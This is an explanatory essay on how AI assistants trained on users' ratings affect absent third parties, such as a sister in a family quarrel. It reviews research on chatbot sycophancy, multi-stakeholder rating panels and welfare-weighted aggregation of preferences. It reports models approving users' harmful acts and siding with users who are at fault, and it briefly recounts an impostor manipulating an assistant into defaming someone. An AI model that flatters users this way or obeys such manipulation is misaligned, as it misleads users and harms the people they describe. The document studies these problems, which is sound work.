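Users have more chances at work to pass the consequences of their mistakes on to somebody else. For their paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including two set at work. In one, the user considers lying about when they sent some documents. In the other, they consider copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Across all the statements, most replies neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. Of the replies that did take a clear side, 47 per cent approved.

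Tom's message blaming Priya for the late report is a milder version of the same thing. A manager who receives it may hold the delay against Priya for months. The experiments on apologies suggest that Tom would be less likely to admit fault after an assistant told him he was right. But they used personal conflicts in general, so they don't show how large the effect is between colleagues, who may have more to lose by admitting a mistake.

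An assistant can also take up colleagues' time, as more assistants now contact other people for their users. In their review of assistants that involve people besides the main user, cited earlier, Chen and colleagues describe research in which an assistant gathers information for one employee by writing to several others. Each request saves that employee effort and creates work for whoever answers it. The employee would probably rate the assistant highly for its thoroughness, but the people who answered its questions would have no way to rate it.

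In another case in the review, an impostor got an assistant to spread false claims about someone else. The assistant failed both its user and the person it defamed. Better loyalty to the user would have helped them both, but it would not have helped the colleagues with the crowded inboxes.

### When the other person gains

The same research contains signs that an assistant can help people outside the conversation. In the experiments on apologies, three-quarters of the people who received a critical reply admitted fault or said sorry. Many of them were imagining themselves in the place of someone Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, so the other person probably deserved an apology. We can't tell how many would have apologised anyway, but it is plausible that a frank assistant leads some people to apologise who otherwise wouldn't.

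Participants rated the critical replies lower, but not by much considering that those replies told them they had behaved badly. A developer who valued the other person's interests even a little could justify accepting the lower ratings.

Chen and colleagues report on a more direct example, a bargaining study in which an AI recommended offers that people could edit or reject. When people overrode the AI, their proposals were sometimes worse deals that left the other side with less than the AI's recommendations would have. Bargaining for goods is simpler than a family quarrel, because a good trade can benefit both sides and the result is easy to measure. But the study shows that helping one person doesn't have to harm another.

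Simple changes can also make an assistant more even-handed. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give two opposing perspectives. On posts whose writers were at fault, GPT-4o had accepted the writer's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did. The instruction reduced the difference to 16 points. Rewriting the user's message in the third person, as if it concerned a stranger, helped less, reducing the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both people from 40 to 35 per cent.

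A user does not always need two perspectives. Someone who is frightened of a partner may take a balanced answer as a reason to stay, and the earlier comparison with Reddit's relationship advice showed that models can already be too slow to recommend leaving. Any children living with the couple are also third parties, and a firm answer may be better for them than a balanced one.

### People who never use the assistant

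The review by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how little research concerns people who never use the assistant. They kept only 58 of the 3,470 papers they screened, and only 23 of the 123 roles in the review's 118 cases of risk belonged to people who were indirectly involved.

That figure slightly overstates the gap. The 100 people in "direct" roles include 41 who dealt with a user through messages or actions an assistant produced. The manager who reads Tom's message would be one of them, even if he or she had never opened the assistant. Adding these 41 to the 23 gives 64 roles, or just over half.

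But few of the 64 closely resemble the sister. Of the 23 indirect roles, 15 belonged to people whom an assistant's microphone or camera picked up, or who happened to be present when it spoke or acted. The other 8 belonged to people whose personal details appeared in a user's emails, messages or files. The main worry about these people is privacy. For example, an assistant might work out something sensitive about a relative from old messages. The sister's problem is different, because the assistant might reveal nothing about her and still persuade the user that she won't mind missing the holiday.

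The largest groups of cases come from offices and other organisations (31 of the 118) and from people's personal assistants (25). Only 6 come from households and families. In a few cases, people shared an account, and one person later used the other's private questions about a disagreement to confront them. The evidence is also often indirect. Chen and colleagues count 94 cases as having empirical support, but these include tests of software in which no one was harmed.

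Their search also had limits. They looked for terms such as "bystander", "non-user" and "third party", which papers on relationship advice seldom use. Neither the experiments on apologies nor the three-week study uses such terms in its abstract, although both are relevant to the people around the user. A paper also had to describe an identifiable risk to be included, and 65 of the papers the researchers read in full did not. The review can't show whether assistants help outsiders more often than they harm them, because a study that found only benefits would not have qualified.

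Of the 118 cases, 32 had a remedy that somebody had built or tested, 70 had only a proposed one, and 16 had neither. Many of the tested remedies control who can see information or give instructions, such as software that recognises different speakers or asks for approval before it acts. These could stop an assistant from reading the sister's messages aloud to a visitor, but they would not make it ask why she couldn't help with the move.

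## Asking the people affected and combining their answers with the user's

A developer who wants the training data to include the sister's view could ask her, or someone who can answer in her place. This is multi-stakeholder elicitation, which means collecting judgments of an assistant's behaviour from several kinds of affected people, not just users.

The main argument for asking the people affected is that users' ratings may contain no information about the harm. If the user gives her sister no weight, she will choose between replies A and B in the same way whether the exclusion barely bothers her sister or ruins her year, so no statistical correction can recover the size of the harm from her choice. A rating from the sister's point of view would supply that information, but the developer would still have to decide who should give the rating and how much it should count.

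### The sister herself

The sister knows what kind of week she had, how much the holiday means to her and whether she would mind some fair criticism. But asking her would reveal the conversation. Even if the developer showed her only the two replies, she would learn that her sister had complained about her and was thinking of leaving her out. The request for a rating could cause the rift that reply B might have prevented. Chen and colleagues list exposing one person's stored data to another among the ways single-user assistants already affect other people, and here the developer would be doing it deliberately. The developer could ask the user's permission first, but users in the worst quarrels would probably refuse.

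The developer could also wait until the holiday is over to ask the sister. By then she will have lived through the consequences of one reply and can only guess about the other, so the developer would have to give different users different replies at random and compare the averages, as in the month-long follow-up proposed earlier.

She may not be the only person affected. Their mother may want both daughters on the holiday, and a cousin may have planned to share a room with the sister. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of software that helps doctors take notes, which affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. It says that listing everyone can seem impossible, and advises designers to identify the people with the most at stake early and involve them throughout. That is practical for a hospital, where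 the same kinds of people are involved every day. In a private conversation, the developer can learn about affected people only from the user, who may never mention the cousin.

Whether the sister would answer honestly depends on how the developer uses her rating. If it is one of a million in a training set, she gains almost nothing by exaggerating. If the assistant consulted her before answering the user, she would have a strong reason to call reply A unbearable. In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but that it will probably matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

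### Paid raters in her place

Without the real sister learning of it, a paid worker could read the user's message and rate both replies as if they were the sister, just as Anthropic's workers rated as if they were the user. The cost would be manageable. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £16,000 for 8,011 rated conversations, or £2 each, and adding a second rating from the other person's side might roughly double it.

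However, the worker knows only what the user's complaint says about the sister, so the information gap remains. Some workers may also overplay the part and reject every critical sentence because they think the developer hired them to object. A developer could test for this by including quarrels in which the absent person was plainly at fault, such as one where the user's brother emptied their mother's savings account, and checking whether the workers accept a reply that says so.

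A better check would compare the workers with real relatives. A few hundred consenting pairs could rate replies about their own quarrels, and workers could then rate the same replies as if they were the absent person. If the workers usually agreed with the relatives, the developer could rely on workers for everyone else. Otherwise, the mismatches would show which harms outsiders tend to miss.

### Models in her place

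A language model could play the sister for even less money, and the developer could run it on every quarrel in the training set. But if the user's message contains little about her, the model has to fill in the rest and will probably describe a typical sister instead of this one. It might portray her as hurt because sisters in stories usually are, when she actually dreads family holidays.

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of simulated stakeholders in healthcare, lists several other reasons for caution. In simulated political debates, models playing a character drifted towards their own default opinions. Models trained with human feedback tend to adapt their answers to the user's stated views, which is a problem when the user's complaint is the only evidence about her sister. Groups of models also converge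 more strongly than groups of people do, so if ten simulated sisters all accept reply A, the developer has learned little more than from asking one.

*Fair Agents* (2026) describes a tourism recommender in which each AI agent represents one stakeholder and follows instructions stating that stakeholder's aims. The paper criticises such methods for assuming that people can state their values clearly and that those values don't change. The sister's wishes might change as soon as the user apologised.

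Developers may not need to simulate the sister. For their experiments on apologies, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each reply considered why someone other than the user might think or feel differently. Two expert annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 85 and 94 per cent of the time, and with each other 85 per cent of the time. A label like this could supply the training signal that Anderson and colleagues proposed, without the developer claiming to know what she wants. But a reply could easily earn the label with an empty sentence, and the label doesn't show whether the rest of the reply is fair to her.

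### Panels of varied people

Several large projects have sought judgments from a wider range of people than the usual pool of paid raters. PRISM and Community Alignment (the dataset from Zhang and colleagues) gathered ratings of replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public what rules an AI model should follow. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine.

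| Project | Who took part | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Replies in their own conversations, on a sliding scale |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | Which of four replies they preferred |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public | Proposed rules for an AI model's behaviour |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people, in small groups | Statements meant to express a group's common ground |

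None of these projects asked people how a private answer would affect someone outside the conversation. PRISM's subject matter came close. It invited participants to discuss what mattered to them, including family and relationships, and "Managing Relationships" became one of its main topics. But each participant rated replies to their own messages, without guidelines on what made a reply good.

PRISM shows how much it matters who is left out. Kirk and colleagues simulated different groups of 100 people choosing one model for everybody, then measured how much other people liked the choice. When only American men chose, Americans as a whole tended to get a model they liked less. When only white Americans chose, average satisfaction appeared to rise slightly, but people who weren't white were worse off. No model was the favourite of a majority. By analogy, a model that only users choose may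 be worse for people who are affected but never asked, though the analogy is imperfect because PRISM measured how much people liked replies in their own conversations. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that some people's preferences may be "incompatible with others' interest".

People on a diverse panel still rate responses as users unless someone asks them about effects on other people. Community Alignment had the smallest agreeability gap of the datasets compared earlier, at 1.5 points, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative panels may help capture people's objections to unwarranted agreement. They also point out that a measured preference depends on what the task asks people to judge, and developers can change that without recruiting anyone new.

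For example, a developer could ask the same panel which reply they would want if they were the user, if they were her sister, and if they didn't know which of the two they were. The last question resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Someone with an equal chance of being either sister can expect −0.5 from reply A and 1 from reply B, so even a selfish person should choose B. The panel would still know only the user's side of the story, but would no longer have a reason to favour her.

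Raters can also choose only among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. The models' English replies matched the values of only 41 per cent of people, and when a model wrote four replies to a prompt, usually none of them reflected traditional values or an emphasis on security. Training on such similar replies taught a model almost nothing about how people's values differ. The researchers got much better results by asking one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values". In the quarrel, too, all four replies might take the user's account for granted, and then even the sister could not vote for one that asks about her reasons.

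Community Alignment might also contain unused evidence on whether raters think about people other than the user at all. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons, and researchers could easily count how often those explanations mention effects on anyone else.

### Rules and joint statements

People who vote on a rule have to think beyond one conversation. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such rules, describes the process behind Collective Constitutional AI. The public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers then selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them into principles, and trained and tested a model on those principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

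A rule such as "do not condemn someone whose side you have not heard" might do well in a vote of this kind, because nearly every voter will sometimes be the user and sometimes the absent relative. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is a form of majority rule. Some people, such as small children, are often affected by advice but can't vote on it. And a popular rule helps the sister only if the model follows it. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had measured how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

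The Habermas Machine comes closest to training on the judgments of people who disagree. Participants in Britain wrote their opinions on issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. The AI drafted a group statement, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Tessler and colleagues used a reward model to steer the drafts towards approval by the whole group rather than by any one member. According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The AI also gave dissenting voices a prominent place in the statements, according to a passage quoted in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024).

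In principle, the sisters could use such a mediator to write a holiday plan both could accept. But both would have to take part, and the user came to the assistant for private advice. Someone afraid of a relative may also approve a statement because refusing would be dangerous, whereas a compromise on the minimum wage exposes nobody in the group to revenge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there is still little evidence on how well language models perform such tasks.

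### One comparison in five

Suppose the developer has found good raters for the sister's side and now has to combine their ratings with the user's. If the user puts no weight on her sister, her score difference is 1, as before, and she picks reply A 73 per cent of the time. The sister's score difference is −4, so the sister would pick A less than 2 per cent of the time.

The simplest method is to pool the comparisons. If the sister supplies 20 per cent of them, the share that A wins is

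0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 2% = 59%

A reward model that learns from this pool still gives A the higher score. But the developer could instead fit a separate reward model to each side's ratings and average the two scores, using the same weights:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0

Now the replies tie. Both calculations use the same people, preferences and 80 to 20 split. The results differ because pooling turns each preference into a choice before averaging, and every choice counts the same however much the person cares.

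| Sister's score difference | A's share of pooled comparisons | A's lead when scores are averaged 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64% | 0.6 |
| −4 | 59% | 0 |
| −40 | 58% | −7.2 |

In the last row, the harm to the sister is ten times as great as in the row above, but A's share of the pool falls by less than half a percentage point. The sister was already choosing B almost every time, so her choices can hardly show a stronger objection. The pool does reflect some differences in how much she minds, as the first two rows show, because a sister who barely minds will sometimes choose A. But she would have to supply about 32 per cent of the comparisons for B to match A's share of the pool. *Fair Agents* notes that RLHF tends to treat disagreement among raters as noise. Here a single pooled score hides a disagreement that comes from a real conflict between two people.

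Averaging the scores is also difficult, because the developer must know how strongly the sister feels. With a score difference of −4, she would choose A only about once in 56 comparisons. If she made 50 such comparisons, there would be a 40 per cent chance that she never chose A, in which case the data could not distinguish a serious loss from a catastrophic one. PRISM's sliding scale avoids this by letting people show how much better one reply is, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people.

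### Strength of feeling and exaggeration

Once strength of feeling counts, people can gain by overstating it. If the sister's ratings gave a difference of −8 instead of −4, the weighted average would fall from 0 to −0.8 and B would win. The user could also overstate how much she needs a quiet holiday.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. If everyone always votes for the reply they prefer, and those votes carry fixed weights, nobody can get a better result by lying. The sister already votes for B, so she can't do anything more to help it win. If people's choices instead reflect how strongly they feel, each person can always do better by exaggerating a little more. Pooled votes therefore resist manipulation because they ignore strength of feeling, which also means they treat a serious loss the same as a catastrophic one.

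One method in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is meant to record how strongly people feel without rewarding exaggeration. Raters divide 100 per cent among the possible answers instead of picking one, so someone who slightly prefers B might give it 55 per cent. The method then attaches a cost to each person's feedback, set so that honest reporting is the best strategy. This could work with paid raters, whose fees a developer can adjust, but it would be hard to justify charging the sister for objecting to her own exclusion.

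### Counting the sister twice

The user in the last example didn't care about her sister at all. If she does care, her rating already includes part of the harm, and adding the sister's rating counts that part again.

Suppose the user has a λp of 0.5 and the developer wants the sisters to count equally. The user's score difference is 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1. Adding her sister's −4 gives −5 instead of the true total of −3, because the harm to the sister is counted one and a half times.

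That does no harm here, because B should win anyway. But suppose the user is recovering from an operation and badly needs a quiet week, so that reply A is worth 6 to her instead of 2. The true total is now 5 − 4 = 1, and A is the better reply. The user's rating already takes her sister into account, so it shows a difference of only 3. Adding the sister's −4 gives −1, and B wins. The user gets the worse reply because she considered her sister's feelings. If she had ignored them, her rating would have shown the full 5 and A would have won.

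The error disappears if the sister is equally considerate. With the same λp of 0.5, her difference becomes −4 + 0.5 × 5, or −1.5, and the two ratings add up to 1.5. This is one and a half times the true total, but the right reply still scores higher. Adding ratings favors the wrong reply mainly when only one of the two people gives weight to the other's interests.

Developers could correct for this by giving the sister's rating less weight. If her interests should have a total weight of w and the user already gives them λp, the developer needs to add only w − λp. But λp varies between users and is hard to measure. It would be simpler to ask each person how good a reply would be for them alone, and let the developer weigh the sisters' interests against each other. People may find it hard to separate effects on themselves from their concern for others, since a user who loves her sister would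 enjoy the holiday less without her. That loss affects the user herself, so it belongs in her rating.

### Welfare as a list of effects

Adding up scores doesn't show how the gains and losses are shared. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more general method that can also limit how much any one person loses. Like the personal reward models described earlier, it treats the value of a reply to each person as a weighted sum of the reply's features.

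For each request z, let α_z (alpha) be the features of reply A minus those of reply B, and let q_z be the probability that the trained assistant gives reply A. The assistant's impact vector, ψ (psi), is

ψ = average over all requests of (q_z − ½) · α_z

Subtracting ½ makes tossing a coin between the two replies the baseline. If θ_n (theta) is person n's list of weights, that person's welfare is

U_n = θ_n · ψ

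In other words, multiply each entry in the impact vector by the person's weight for it, then add up the results.

If the quarrel were the only request and the features were the effects on each sister, α would be (1, −4). An assistant that gives reply A 59 per cent of the time has an impact of 0.09 × (1, −4), or (0.09, −0.36). The user, who cares only about the first entry, is slightly better off than with a coin toss. Her sister, who cares only about the second, loses four times as much as the user gains.

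This step simplifies the math because welfare depends on a model's internal numbers in a complicated way but is proportional to the impact vector, so doubling the impact doubles everyone's gain or loss. A developer can therefore choose an impact with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best option within fixed limits, and then find a model that produces it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model exists for all but the most extreme impacts, which a model can only approach.

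### Limits on harm and fair sacrifices

A developer can apply the welfare floors mentioned earlier. Suppose it gives the user 90 per cent of the weight and her sister 10 per cent. Reply A then has the higher weighted score, so the assistant should always give it, which leaves the sister at −2. A floor of −0.5 on the sister's average score would limit A to 62.5 per cent of such quarrels. This resembles the earlier standard of putting the user first within limits.

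Floors can also protect the user. With equal weights, the best policy is to always give reply B, which leaves the user at −0.5 and her sister at 2. If neither of them may do worse than a coin toss, the assistant has to toss a coin, because favouring either reply puts one of them below zero. Their total then falls from 1.5 to 0. A lower floor could, for example, let each person lose no more than 5 per cent of the most they could have gained.

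Another constraint allows a personal loss if it brings enough benefit to everyone. It uses a number g, between 0 and 1, for how much public spirit the developer expects of people:

(1 − g) × personal loss ≤ g × gain in average welfare

If the developer moves from a coin toss to always giving B, the user loses 0.5 and the sisters' average welfare rises by 0.75. The constraint allows this if g is at least 0.4. If g is lower, the developer would be asking too much of the user and has to stay with the coin toss. Unlike λ, which describes how much a user actually cares about her sister, g is a choice about how much the developer may ask of the user.

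A floor limits the average harm to a person but not the harm in any one conversation, because this method averages each person's welfare over all requests. If the sister also uses the assistant, its help with fifty emails could make up for one conversation that made her lose the holiday, and her average would stay above the floor. To protect her in the quarrel itself, the developer would need a separate floor for requests in which she is the absent party.

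### Tests on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on Community Alignment and three other sets of human choices, which covered which patient should receive a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, and whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash.

The table shows how much total welfare people would lose under the random-rater lottery described earlier, compared with the best possible policy. The figures assume that everyone has equal influence and always votes for the option they prefer.

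| Choices | Welfare lost | Average lead of the majority over the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Unavoidable crashes | 41.8% | 41 points |

The lottery did worse where people disagreed more. Even the policy with the highest total left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. The floors prevented this but lowered the total, mostly because protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences made the result worse for everyone else. A developer judged on average satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave such people out of the panel.

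The results may understate the problem for third parties. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the lottery can lose almost all of the possible welfare in the worst case, when a few people feel very strongly and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. They found no such pattern in these datasets, but a quarrel can easily produce it when many users mildly prefer a soothing reply that badly hurts a few relatives. Adding the relatives' ratings could make the worst case much more common.

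Three of the four datasets show that people can judge effects on others when asked. The food data came from 19 people with different stakes in a food-rescue programme, who each compared possible recipients 45 times. They largely agreed on which considerations should count in an organisation's favour and differed mainly on how much each should count. The kidney data were similar, but people disagreed much more about the crashes, so asking about other people's interests doesn't guarantee agreement.

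### People without an estimate

The method can protect only people whose preferences someone has estimated, and the estimates can be rough. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only annotators who had given at least 20 responses, and their model correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the choices it had not seen. They also split each annotator's data at random and used each half to estimate how much every person's participation affected everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. These "externalities" are also effects of one rater on another, so they leave out the sister, who has rated nothing.

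A developer could get around this by setting a floor for a group instead of one person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the same mathematics works with a group's average preferences. The group could be people whom users complain about, and the developer could estimate their preferences from real relatives or from paid raters standing in for them. The sister would then have some protection even if she never heard about the conversation.

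But the same group would include the controlling husband from the Reddit post described earlier. He would give a very low rating to a reply that told his wife to plan her exit, and a floor based on his preferences would make such replies rarer. The developer would have to decide whose objections deserve protection before estimating anything, and would usually have only the user's account of who did what. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to others to say who should make such choices, but they point out that developers already make them whenever they choose which raters to recruit. So far, the interests of most people in the sister's position have received only the weight the user happened to give them.
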